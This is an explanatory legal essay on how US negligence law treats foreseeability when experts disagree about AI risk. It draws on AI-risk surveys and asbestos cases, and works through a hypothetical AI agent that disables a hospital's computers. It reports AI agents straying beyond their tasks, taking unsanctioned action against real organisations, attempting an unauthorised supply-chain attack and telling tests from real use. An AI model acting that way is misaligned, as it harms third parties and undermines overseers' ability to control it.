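# Foreseeability in negligence law when experts disagree about AI risks

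## What must be foreseeable in a negligence case, and who decides?

Negligence law makes people pay for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care. It is part of tort law, the civil rules under which an injured person can sue for compensation. In the United States, it is mostly state law developed by judges case by case. Much of negligence law depends on foreseeability, which means whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have recognised the risk before the harm occurred. This is usually easy to judge. For example, a court doesn't need an expert to conclude that a driver speeding past a school gate could foresee hitting a child. Courts will need experts to judge the risks of advanced AI, but the experts disagree. Some expect the most capable systems to cause serious damage, while others think the danger is remote or the evidence for it is weak. Courts have no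 settled line of cases on how to treat this disagreement.

Negligence is still the claim that most clearly applies to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. As van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, a company already owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract. It is less clear that other claims apply. Courts are slow to extend strict liability, which needs no proof of carelessness, to new activities. Products liability, the special rules for defective products, applies only if a court will call the AI system a product. Opinion seems to be shifting on this question. Van der Merwe and colleagues thought the usual answer for most software was no, whereas Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, finds courts and policymakers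 increasingly open to the label. A negligence claim is available either way. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, adds that tort law largely governs frontier development for now because regulators do so little in advance. In October 2024, the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law carry weight in court, approved a project to derive principles for AI harm from existing tort doctrine.

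Suppose a frontier developer releases an AI agent, a system that carries out long computer tasks with little human supervision. Beforehand, several outside experts publicly warned that such agents might damage networks they were never asked to touch. Other equally qualified experts called the agent safe. A company that supplies a hospital gives the agent a routine job, and while doing it the agent disables the hospital's computers. Surgeons postpone an operation, and the patient suffers lasting injury and sues the developer.

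### The elements of the claim

In most states the patient must prove five things, each to the standard of "more likely than not". Some courts count four because they combine the two kinds of cause.

| Element | What the patient must show | Who usually decides | Role of foreseeability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | The developer had a legal obligation to take care towards her | Judge | Important in most states, none in a few |
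| Breach | The developer took less care than was reasonable | Jury | How likely and how severe the possible harms looked beforehand |
| Factual cause | With proper care, she would have escaped the injury | Jury | None |
| Proximate cause | Her injury is of the kind that made the conduct risky | Jury | Whether this sort of injury, to this sort of person, was in prospect |
| Injury | She suffered harm that the law compensates | Jury | None |

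The injury requirement already rules out some claimants. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) explains that bodily harm and property damage are the standard cases, while courts often dismiss claims for purely financial loss. The patient therefore has a stronger claim than the hospital would have if it sued only for lost revenue.

A judge can end a claim before trial by granting summary judgment if no reasonable jury could find for the plaintiff on the evidence. This standard is hard for a defendant to meet on breach or cause. But duty is a question of law, so the judge decides it and need not ask what a reasonable jury might think.

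### A general question at breach, a specific one at proximate cause

Cardi's *Purging Foreseeability* explains how courts use foreseeability differently at different points in a negligence case. To decide breach, the jury looks forward from the time of the conduct and considers how likely injury was, how bad the foreseeable injuries were, and what it would have taken to avoid them. In one of Cardi's illustrations, a man pulls his car onto the shoulder to watch the sunset, and a passing car hits it. Stopping there might be reasonable on an empty country road, but it looks careless on the Long Island Expressway at rush hour, where a collision is more likely and likely to be worse.

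What happened afterwards does not matter at this point. Cardi imagines two friends who drink the same amount and pass out while driving home. One knocks over a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers in a parked car. They will owe very different damages, but they were equally negligent because each exposed other people to the same range of dangers. By the same reasoning, a jury deciding whether the AI developer breached its duty would consider all the harms a reasonable developer would have foreseen from the agent, such as deleted files, emptied bank accounts and crashed networks. The patient would not need to show that anyone had anticipated a postponed operation.

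To decide proximate cause, the jury starts from the injury and asks whether it was foreseeable. Even a careless defendant escapes liability if the harm was of an unforeseeable type, came about in an unforeseeable way, or fell on an unforeseeable person. The standard illustration is *The Wagon Mound*, a 1961 decision of the Privy Council in London on an appeal from Australia. A ship's crew let furnace oil spill into Sydney Harbour. The foreseeable danger was that the oil would congeal on the docks and interfere with their use, and that was enough to make the crew careless. But a spark from a welder's torch ignited cotton floating in the oil, the oil caught fire, and the plaintiff's dock burned. The court concluded from the evidence that nobody could have foreseen a fire, so the shipowner did not have to pay for the fire damage.

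If the experts had warned only that the agent might help criminals steal money, the patient could perhaps prove that the developer was careless in releasing it, but she might still lose, because a hospital outage is not the harm that made the release careless. A warning about damage to other people's networks would support her claim much better.

How foreseeable an accident seems depends on how one describes it. Abungu expects plaintiffs in AI cases to frame the risk in general terms and developers to emphasize the particular chain of events. The same accident could accurately be described as "injury to people who rely on a computer network", which sounds foreseeable, or as "injury to a surgical patient because a supplier's agent strayed from an unrelated task", which sounds like a freak accident. Courts have not always been strict about such chains. Cardi cites *Hines v. Morrow*, a 1921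 Texas decision in which a pothole stalled a car and a passer-by who tried to tow it out got his wooden leg stuck in the mud. A loop in the tow rope then caught his good leg and broke it. The court found this foreseeable as a matter of law.

*Foreseeability Conventions*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, discusses the conventions that lawyers and judges have settled on for how general the description should be in recurring kinds of accident. Courts have seen too few injuries by AI agents to develop such a convention for them, so the parties in the hospital case would probably have to argue about how general the description should be without one.

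### Palsgraf and the division between judge and jury

The argument over who should decide what is foreseeable goes back to *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.*, which New York's highest court decided in 1928. Helen Palsgraf was waiting on a platform when a railroad guard some distance away dislodged a man's package while helping him onto a train. The package held fireworks, which exploded and injured her. A jury found for her, but the court overturned the verdict.

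Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the majority, held that the railroad owed her no duty. He reasoned that a person owes care only to those he could foresee endangering, and that nothing about a man with a parcel suggested danger to a woman further down the platform. William Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes a duty of care to the world at large. He treated whether her injury was too remote from the guard's mistake as a question of proximate cause, which a jury should decide by considering fairness.

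Both judges were concerned with the foreseeability of much the same thing. What they disagreed about was which element it belonged to, and that settles who decides. Under Cardozo's approach a judge can end the case by ruling that the plaintiff stood outside the zone of danger. Under Andrews's approach the case normally goes to the jury. Hylton, in *New Private Law Theory and Tort Law*, reads the majority opinion as an attempt to make a certain class of cases more predictable by moving the decision from juries to judges. (In England, where judges almost always try negligence claims alone, much less hangs on the distinction.)

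The patient's position in the hospital case resembles Mrs Palsgraf's. She never used the agent, and the harm reached her through a supplier and a hospital. Her experts will say that any reasonable developer knew such agents could bring down systems that strangers depend on, and the developer's experts will deny it. If foreseeability is treated as a question of breach or proximate cause, the disagreement helps her reach a jury, because a judge will find it hard to say that no reasonable person could side with qualified experts whose evidence has been admitted. If it is treated as a question of duty, the judge can weigh the competing expert evidence and rule for the developer. Cardi objects to using foreseeability to decide duty largely because it lets judges decide breach and proximate cause as if they were questions of duty, without the deference they would otherwise owe to juries.

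### How the states differ on duty

The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential 2010 summary of the law, responded to the same complaint. It removed foreseeability from the question of duty and left it for the jury to consider when deciding breach. The type of harm that was foreseeable still matters in setting the limits of liability. A few state supreme courts had already removed foreseeability from duty or made a similar change.

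In *Gipson v. Kasey* (2007), the Arizona Supreme Court held that foreseeability has no place in deciding whether a defendant owed a duty. At a staff party where people were drinking, a man gave some of his prescription painkillers to a colleague's girlfriend. The colleague took the pills from her and died that night from the combination of alcohol and oxycodone. The lower appeal court had relied partly on foreseeability in finding a duty. The Supreme Court agreed that there was a duty, but based it on the statutes that forbid people to hand out prescription drugs. It reasoned that whether a particular defendant could have foreseen a particular injury depends on the facts, which are for the jury, and that talk of foreseeability also tends to obscure a judge's real reasons.

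Wisconsin follows Andrews. In *Behrendt v. Gulf Underwriters Insurance*, Crooks (2009) wrote for the state's supreme court that everyone must use ordinary care in everything they do, and that foreseeability helps determine whether they did. Workers at a metal firm had welded a tank from scrap as a favour. Its new owner later had it altered so that he could empty it with compressed air, and years afterwards it exploded and hurt one of his employees. The lower court had held that the firm owed the employee no duty because nobody could have foreseen these events. The supreme court held that the firm did owe him a duty, but still dismissed the claim. It said that the firm banned its workers from making pressurised tanks as side jobs and that the risk was not foreseeable, so no reasonable jury could find a breach.

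Moving foreseeability out of duty therefore does not guarantee that a plaintiff's case will reach a jury, although the hospital patient's case would be harder to dismiss as unforeseeable than that of the man with the tank, because she could point to published warnings. In Wisconsin the developer owes her a duty of care from the start, whereas in Arizona she would have to establish one from a recognised relationship or from public policy, which usually means a statute. The Arizona court has since refused to presume a duty. A stranger injured by a new technology on which the legislature has said little could therefore be worse off in Arizona than if she had to argue about foreseeability.

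Most states have kept foreseeability as part of duty. *Close Encounters of the Third Kind* (Steenson, 2023) surveys the decisions and records that Delaware, Indiana and Kansas expressly rejected the Restatement's approach. The states that keep foreseeability in duty differ mainly in how closely the judge looks at the facts.

Florida's judges ask only whether the defendant's conduct created a general zone of risk. When the blade of a trenching machine struck a buried power cable and injured the operator, the state's supreme court said that power equipment plainly creates such a zone, and left the details to the jury. Indiana's judges likewise consider the broad type of plaintiff and harm, but plaintiffs can still lose under this test. When a man was shot in a neighbourhood bar, Indiana's supreme court applied it and held that such a shooting is unforeseeable as a matter of law. In a later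 case about a fight in a bar's car park at closing time, the majority also considered whether the bar had reason to expect imminent harm. A dissenting judge warned that close cases would now end in summary judgment for defendants.

Courts in Minnesota and Connecticut ask whether the specific harm or danger was foreseeable. This test sounds much stricter, though Minnesota's courts soften it by sending close cases to the jury. Citing Cardi's 2011 review of every American jurisdiction, Abungu reports that most courts likewise examine the particular plaintiff's injury or risk. Others claim to reason by category but end up relying on the facts of the case, and only a handful consistently reason by category. Abungu says little has changed since then, and proposes broader categories for AI agents.

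A Texas case that Steenson describes shows how this could affect a dispute among AI experts. Criminals had assaulted and robbed a visitor at an apartment complex, and he sued the owner for failing to make the place safe. The trial judge held a two-day hearing on duty, with opposing experts, and found that the owner owed none. The Texas Supreme Court upheld the result because the visitor had offered no evidence of what prevention would have cost the owner. Justice Don Willett agreed with the outcome but was troubled that the judge had in effect tried the questions of breach and proximate cause, which Texas law generally leaves to jurors. If the hospital patient sued in Texas, a single judge might hear her experts and the developer's in the same way, and end the case before it reached a jury. In Oregon, where the supreme court regards negligence as an expression of community values, the question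 would go to a jury in all but the most extreme cases.

Judges can also decline to impose a duty for reasons unrelated to foreseeability. When a power company's gross negligence caused a widespread blackout, New York's highest court held that the company owed no duty to non-customers, because unlimited claims could ruin it and endanger the electricity supply. Courts might reason similarly if an AI agent disabled a hundred hospitals in one night. Van der Merwe and colleagues suspect that courts sometimes call an injury unforeseeable when they mean that liability for it would be unfair or undesirable.

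### What the developer knew, and when

A defendant can foresee a risk through actual or constructive knowledge. A defendant has actual knowledge if it was aware of the danger. The man in *Gipson v. Kasey*, for example, knew that mixing his pills with alcohol could kill, and said nothing. A defendant has constructive knowledge if it should have been aware of the danger, whether or not it was. Constructive knowledge is enough for negligence, because otherwise defendants could avoid liability by not looking into risks.

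According to Choi, a court would expect anyone who builds AI models, hobbyist or professional, to know what a reasonably prudent builder would know, and would not excuse ignorance of a common technique. It would not require them to have put cutting-edge research into practice, especially if the field had not yet absorbed it. Many warnings about AI fall between common technique and cutting-edge research, because they are widely known but not widely accepted.

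Van der Merwe and colleagues think that warnings from experts in industry and academia will tend to support a finding of foreseeability, at least where the danger is serious misuse of a model by a third party, and especially since many developers acknowledge the danger themselves. That seems right, but a developer in the hospital case that had read both the warnings and the experts who said the agent was not dangerous would have actual knowledge only that some experts were worried, not that the agent was dangerous.

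Courts judge knowledge as of the time of the conduct. After the outage, everyone knows that the agent could disable a hospital, but a jury should disregard that, though jurors may find this hard. A paper published a month after the release cannot show what a reasonable developer would have known on release day. It may still be relevant if the developer was running the agent on its own servers, because leaving the agent on is also conduct, and the patient could argue that a reasonable company would have read the paper and acted before the outage.

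### Where expert disagreement enters

The experts in the hospital case may disagree about whether the risk was knowable, meaning whether anyone could have learned before the release that agents like this one were prone to damaging outside networks. This is the dispute most people have in mind when they say that experts disagree about AI. It bears on breach and proximate cause, and in most states on duty too, so either a judge or a jury may resolve it.

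Experts who agree that the danger was real can still disagree about whether the developer should have taken a given precaution. Testing the agent for another three months, or restricting the networks it could reach, would have delayed or weakened a useful product. Whether the precaution was worth that is a question of breach, which the jury normally decides. Choi doubts that the test of reasonable care works well where professional opinion is deeply split, and cites software as a warning. Long efforts to define reasonable software development have produced rival factions and little evidence that any one method is safer. Choi is more hopeful about AI, because a fairly small group of developers use similar techniques and may come to agree on standard practice.

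The remaining dispute is over factual cause. In the hospital case, records may well show that the agent shut the computers down. (In other cases even this can be hard to prove, since a person whose bank password has been stolen may never learn that AI was involved.) But the patient must also prove that she would not have been injured if the developer had taken reasonable care, and the developer can reply, as Choi anticipates, that further safety measures would not have prevented the injury. An expert who thinks that nobody yet knows how to make such agents reliable could both help and hurt her case. His evidence supports her claim that the release was dangerous, but under cross-examination he may have to concede that three more months of testing would have found nothing. If the carelessness she alleges is the failure to test, she has then not proved factual cause. She would do better to argue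 that the developer should not have released the agent at all. The link to her injury would then be easy to prove, but she would have the harder task of persuading a jury that reasonable care required a company to withhold a product that many experts had called safe.

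## What do experts disagree about when they disagree about AI risk?

In the hospital case, the patient's expert could say that AI agents are capable of damaging networks outside their task, the developer's expert could say that they hardly ever do so, and both could be right. Expert disagreement about AI risk usually mixes four questions: whether a kind of harm can happen at all, how likely it is, when it might come, and whether any precaution would help. A court would treat these questions differently, and experts are closer together on some of them than the public debate suggests.

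### Where each question matters in court

Whether a harm can happen matters most for proximate cause, and for duty in states that consider foreseeability when deciding duty. An AI developer has the shipowner's defence in *The Wagon Mound* only if no reasonable developer would have foreseen the kind of harm that followed. Published warnings from qualified people make this hard to argue, even if most of their colleagues disagreed.

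How likely the harm is matters mainly at breach. Much of the disagreement about AI is of this sort, and it hides a good deal of agreement. An expert who puts the chance of some harm at 1% and another who puts it at 30% both think it can happen. The developer's lawyer could use the lower figure to argue that a precaution was not worth its cost, but could hardly use it to argue that nobody had thought of the danger. (A court might still find a small enough chance too remote to count as foreseeable.)

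Timing matters because courts judge a developer's knowledge as of when it acted. An expert who expects serious trouble from the systems of 2035 has said nothing about an agent on sale in 2026. But a developer can't rely for long on experts who said a danger was years away, because their opinion is out of date once a model has the capability that creates the danger.

A precaution's effectiveness is relevant to both breach and factual cause. Reasonable care does not require a useless precaution, and omitting one does not cause anyone's injury.

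### What the newest surveys found

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading each other's answers and reasons. The survey covered 24 kinds of risk. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

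The experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies took no new precautions. For weapons and cyberattacks, the figure was 21%. The experts disagreed most about how likely catastrophe was. Their central estimates clustered around "substantial" harm, which the survey defined as 1 to 99 casualties or $1 million to $100 million in losses. Saeri and colleagues think the spread of answers suggests that experts are unsure how large the harm will be, rather than whether there will be any. This matters for negligence because a typical claim concerns one injured person or a handful, and few of these experts seem to doubt that AI will cause harm on that scale. However, a view about AI in general does not show what a particular product could do.

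*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports forecasts from May and June 2026 about something closer to what a court might see. Forecasters estimated the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median AI expert said 62%, the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of predicting events) said 70%, and the general public said 35%. The forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. The second is close to the accident in the hospital case.

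Both the experts and the superforecasters thought that if such an event happens at all, there is a one-in-four chance it happens by 2031 and an even chance it happens by 2035. Multiplying the experts' median answers gives very roughly a 15% chance by 2031. The Delphi panel was more pessimistic, giving a 21% chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks alone, over a slightly shorter period.

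The two figures aren't fully comparable. Saeri and colleagues also counted intangible harms, such as the collapse of democracy, and reported a mean, which a few very high answers can pull up. But the mix of participants probably explains some of the gap. Saeri and colleagues recruited specialists in AI risk, some of whom put themselves forward, and acknowledge that such people may worry more than other experts. They also cite earlier research in which subject experts often gave extreme outcomes much higher odds than superforecasters did. A developer's lawyer would surely raise this in cross-examination. The argument would be less effective against the 2026 forecasts of a smaller disaster, where the superforecasters gave the higher figure.

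The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about a far larger disaster, in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The answers depended heavily on how fast AI advances. These are the median expert's estimates:

| AI progress up to 2030 | Chance by 2030 | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
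| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work | 1% | 5% | 10% |

By 2030 the risk is about twelve times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one. Two experts who give very different risk estimates may therefore agree about how dangerous a given system would be and disagree only about when somebody will build it. If an expert testifies that a danger is negligible, a court could usefully ask what pace of progress the expert assumed and whether the developer's own models had already advanced faster than that.

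The surveys provide much less evidence on whether precautions would help. Saeri and colleagues had their panel repeat the estimates assuming that governments and companies make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce risk. The average estimated chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks fell from 21% to 12%. For misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals that conflict with what people want, it fell from about 17% to 9%. So the panel thought precautions in general would help a lot, though it still gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. But each expert had to imagine what the efforts would be, and nobody asked which of them would work, so the hospital patient could not use these figures to prove that three more months of testing would have saved her.

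### Why experts differ, and what the sceptics say

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind experts' risk estimates. Field took the main objections that AI experts had raised to arguments about existential risk in 42 interviews, turned them into nine short statements, and asked 111 AI researchers and engineers how far they agreed with each one. The respondents fell into two clusters, with some seeing AI as a tool that people can control and others seeing it as an agent that people may not be able to control.

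On the sceptical side, 37% agreed that "future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives", 35% that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and 43% that "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

The sceptics have a serious argument that AI will be like other tools, whose users notice malfunctions, stop the tools and fix them. Some forecasters in the 2026 survey similarly expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to impose protections before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. The sceptics can also point out that there is no historical record from which to calculate the odds of a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Saeri and colleagues concede that this makes such estimates especially hard to calibrate. An engineer could therefore reasonably give little weight to a figure of 9% or 17%.

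However, these arguments are about catastrophe and would do little to help the developer in the hospital case. A tool with no goals of its own can still shut down a hospital's computers. Smaller disasters would also have to happen before they could warn people in time to prevent a catastrophe, and those hurt in them may well sue.

The two camps also overlap. In Field's survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% called those risks overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. A witness who holds both views could be useful to either side.

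Field suggests that unfamiliarity explains part of the disagreement, because the least concerned respondents also knew the least about AI safety research. For example, 63% had at most heard the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as protecting themselves. But lack of concern could also cause the unfamiliarity, since people who find a set of arguments unconvincing tend to stop reading about it. The sample was also small, as only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and about ten respondents were safety researchers. If Field is even partly right, though, disagreement that comes from unfamiliarity is a poor defence for a frontier developer. Constructive knowledge includes what a company should have read, and a company that builds the most capable models can hardly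 say that it didn't know the literature.

Some disagreement among experts is about values. Saeri and colleagues also asked who is responsible for dealing with each risk, and for nearly every risk the median expert rated developers of general-purpose AI "highly" or "primarily" responsible. The experts differed about the responsibility of some others, such as the companies that supply computing power and data, and Saeri and colleagues thought that more data would not settle these differences. Judges and juries decide such questions in every negligence case, and AI experts have no special authority on them.

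### From chatbots to extinction

Experts disagree least about harms that have already happened. Self-harm after conversations with a chatbot is probably the least contested harm attributed to AI, because families have already sued over particular deaths. The dispute is mostly about specific causation, meaning whether the chatbot contributed to this person's death or he would have died anyway. The closest category in the Delphi study, "overreliance and unsafe use", ranked eighth of 24 when the experts chose the risks that most concerned them, but twentieth when they rated severity. The severity ranking reflects harm to the world as a whole, and a family suing over one death does not need to show harm on that scale.

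The risk of AI cyberattacks has quickly become much less contested. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that a model had for the first time completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In December the institute described a much harder test in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated network with stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. Two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while an earlier one, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and that the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on security,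 told them to reassess their resilience now.

An expert who said in March 2026 that no model could do this alone would have had respectable evidence, but the same testimony about a model released after these tests would be very hard to defend. Experts could still argue about likelihood, because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse, which are on in ordinary use, and nobody was actively defending the network. OpenAI says that in its tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer could present that as proof of care, though a plaintiff could reply that Astra failed to refuse about one request in twelve.

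The evidence has also changed for injuries that involve no criminal, such as the hospital patient's. In 2026 the AI Security Institute disclosed that, during a routine cyber test, AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". It later examined why one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which reaches its targets through software or suppliers they depend on. A developer would now find it difficult to argue that agents cannot stray outside their task and affect strangers. Experts can still reasonably disagree about how often agents do this in ordinary commercial work.

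Experts have less evidence to go on with biological weapons. Saeri and colleagues put these in the same category as cyberattacks, so their 21% can't be split between the two. They did find more disagreement about "dangerous capabilities", which include weapons design, than about harms with a track record, such as cybercrime. A court would probably hear argument about precautions and about how much a model adds to what a would-be attacker could learn elsewhere. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute reported on one precaution, removing dangerous material from the data used to train protein models that anyone can download. This worked, but the protection might not survive further training.

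Loss of control means that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Experts still disagree about whether this harm is plausible at all. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence by a large group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, described three groups: experts who considered loss of control implausible, those who considered it likely, and those who thought it had a modest likelihood but deserved attention because it would be so severe. The third group's probability estimates may be closer to those of the sceptics, but they agree with the second group that somebody should prepare. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a joint statement, repeated this description, along with the broad agreement at the time that existing systems were not capable of it.

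The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, recorded progress in abilities relevant to loss of control. Some models, for example, could distinguish a test from real use. The report still found "insufficient evidence to reliably determine" whether and how today's capabilities would lead to loss of control. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, it also cautioned that experts' views on the likelihood vary widely. The incidents that the AI Security Institute disclosed later in the year fall well short of loss of control, but they make it harder to dismiss the idea as pure speculation.

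Extinction is the most contested harm. In May 2023, many prominent AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement that called for making the reduction of this risk a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Field notes that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, another leading AI researcher, thinks it is effectively zero.

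A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and most gave answers between the extremes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered this version of the question. Their median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so a minority must have given much higher figures. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience a slightly different version, the median answer was around 50%. The organisers attribute the gap mainly to who chose to attend, the change in wording, and more than two years of progress in AI. A lawyer who quotes a single figure for what "experts" believe should expect to be asked which experts gave it and when.

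No court will ever hear a claim for human extinction, but the dispute about extinction could affect ordinary cases if a developer used it to suggest that the whole subject of AI risk is unsettled. The hospital patient's lawyer would have to keep the judge's attention on the narrower question of what experts knew on the day of release about agents that damage other people's networks.

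## How much evidence made the dangers of asbestos foreseeable?

Courts have often had to work out what experts knew at a particular time, many times in lawsuits over asbestos. Shipyards, factories and builders used this fibrous, heat-resistant mineral as insulation. Its dust causes asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. Both usually appear at least ten years after a worker first breathes the dust, and often several decades after. Someone who fell ill in 1969 therefore had to show what a manufacturer should have known in 1940 or 1950, when there was less evidence and some of it was reassuring.

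### What scientists knew, and when

Most of the history comes from two judgments. In the United States, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court that covers Texas, decided *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* in 1973. In England, the Court of Appeal decided *White v Secretary of State for Health and Social Care* in 2024.

| Year | Evidence | What it left uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 1924 | A British doctor described severe lung scarring in a woman who had woven asbestos for 20 years | Whether one case meant much |
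| 1930 | Merewether and Price found scarring in 81% of British asbestos workers with at least 20 years in the job, and in none with less than five | Whether people who breathed much less dust were in danger |
| 1934 | Doctors reported asbestosis in insulation workers | How common it was in that trade |
| 1938 | The US Public Health Service documented the risk in textile factories and urged precautions | Whether the same was true outside the factories |
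| 1945 | A survey of insulation workers in Navy shipyards found three cases of asbestosis | Whether the men had worked long enough for the disease to show |
| 1947 | An association of industrial hygienists suggested a limit of five million dust particles per cubic foot of air | Whether the limit was low enough (the association cut it to two million in 1968) |
| 1960 | Wagner reported a possible link between asbestos and mesothelioma in South Africa | How little dust could cause it |
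| 1965 | Newhouse and Thompson found the link in London, and Selikoff and colleagues found asbestosis in almost half of the American insulation workers they examined | Very little |

The manufacturers' best evidence was the 1945 survey, in which Fleischer, Drinker and colleagues concluded that covering naval vessels with asbestos was "a relatively safe operation". But 95% of the men they examined had been in the trade for less than ten years, and doctors usually can't diagnose asbestosis until ten to twenty years after first exposure.

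The 1965 figures show how little such a survey could have found. Only 10% of insulation workers who had started less than ten years earlier had an abnormal X-ray, all with minimal scarring, compared with 94% of those who had started at least forty years earlier. A survey of newcomers would have looked reassuring, even though the trade eventually scarred almost everyone's lungs. A short test of an AI agent could mislead in the same way if the agent strays from its task only on long jobs.

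### Borel and the expert manufacturer

Clarence Borel worked as an insulator, mostly in Texas, from 1936 until asbestosis disabled him in 1969. He knew the dust was bad for him, but he and his workmates believed that it dissolved in the lungs. He sued eleven manufacturers but died before the trial, and his widow took over the claim. The jury found four of the six manufacturers still in the case negligent, but it also found that Borel had been careless of his own safety, which under Texas law at the time defeated the negligence claim. The jury found all six strictly liable and set the damages at $79,436.

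The appeal concerned strict liability, but the reasoning also applies to negligence, because the Fifth Circuit held that a seller accused of failing to warn is liable only for dangers that were reasonably foreseeable, and that this requirement "coincides with the standard of due care in negligence cases".

The manufacturers argued that nobody could have foreseen the danger of inhaling asbestos until about 1968. They said that because asbestosis develops slowly, Borel must have contracted it well before then, when they had no reason to warn him.

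The court answered that the argument failed even on the manufacturers' own dates. Each exposure adds to the damage, so the dust Borel breathed in 1968 could have made him worse. (The court also relaxed the usual proof of causation, since nobody could tell which manufacturer's dust had caused which harm.) In any case, ample evidence showed that the danger was widely recognised by the 1930s. One expert testified that "dozens and dozens" of articles on asbestos and its effects had appeared before 1935. The manufacturers' own expert, Clark Cooper, agreed that it was common knowledge in the 1930s that inhaling the dust caused asbestosis, but added that people then thought modest exposure was safe enough. The 1945 survey also gave the manufacturers little support, because it recommended ventilation and respirators and cautioned that steady work in heavy dust would have produced many more cases.

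The court held manufacturers to the knowledge and skill of an expert. Each must therefore keep up with scientific research on its product and is presumed to know what that research shows. A company that sold asbestos in 1940 could not plead ignorance of a Public Health Service report on textile mills, even though a building contractor might reasonably never have seen it.

A manufacturer must also test its product, and its research must be "commensurate with the dangers involved". It may not "rely unquestioningly on others to sound the hue and cry". None of the six companies had tested the effect of its product on insulation workers. None had checked whether these workers were breathing more dust than the 1947 guideline allowed, or whether the guideline was sound. Any gaps in the published research on insulation workers existed partly because the companies best placed to study them had not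 done so.

Frontier AI developers could face a similar argument. By late 2026 they knew that AI agents had acted without authorisation against real organisations during a British government cyber test. A developer might reply that nobody had shown the same behaviour in ordinary office work, much as asbestos companies said the early studies were about textile mills. A jury applying *Borel* could ask why the developer hadn't found out, since it had the agent and the means to test it.

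*Borel* also set a low threshold for when a foreseeable danger calls for a warning. The court relied on an earlier decision that the maker of a polio vaccine should have disclosed a one-in-a-million chance of catching polio from it, because people are entitled to decide for themselves whether to take such a risk. Three of the asbestos companies pointed out that they had put cautions on their packages from 1964 or 1966. These said only that inhaling a lot of asbestos over long periods "may be harmful", and the court thought a jury could find them both too mild and too late. However, the vaccine case differs from one in which half the experts think the risk is imaginary, because nobody disputed that the vaccine sometimes caused polio.

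*Borel* settles less about disputed science than its broad language suggests. The appeals court decided only that the jury "was entitled to find" the danger foreseeable, meaning that reasonable people could reach that conclusion on the evidence. The same jury had found two of the six companies not negligent in failing to warn of the same danger, a result the court called puzzling but let stand. Another jury might have accepted the manufacturers' date of 1968.

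The other reason is that heavy asbestos dust was generally accepted to be dangerous by the time Borel started work, as the experts on both sides agreed. It was still uncertain whether insulation workers breathed enough of the dust to be in danger, but a company with an expert's knowledge should have suspected that they might. *Borel* would help a plaintiff argue that an accepted danger extended to a new group of victims, but it would help much less if most experts had denied the danger.

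### Could a manufacturer say that nobody could have known?

In later cases, manufacturers argued that the danger was beyond the state of the art, meaning the scientific and technical knowledge available when they sold the product. This is clearly a defense to negligence, but courts disagreed about whether it was also a defense to strict liability. In deciding that question, they discussed at length what counts as knowable.

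The defence failed completely in the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982). Workers and widows were suing over exposure dating back as far as the 1930s. The manufacturers said that until the 1960s the medical profession thought only textile workers were in danger, because they breathed far more dust than people in places like shipyards. The court assumed without deciding that this was true, but held that it made no difference in strict liability, because the product was unsafe without a warning whether or not anybody could have known that.

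One of the court's reasons was that the cost of injuries should fall on those who make and buy a product rather than on the people it injures. Another was that the state of the art depends partly on how much manufacturers spend on safety research. If they have to pay even for dangers they could not have discovered, they have a reason to spend more on that research.

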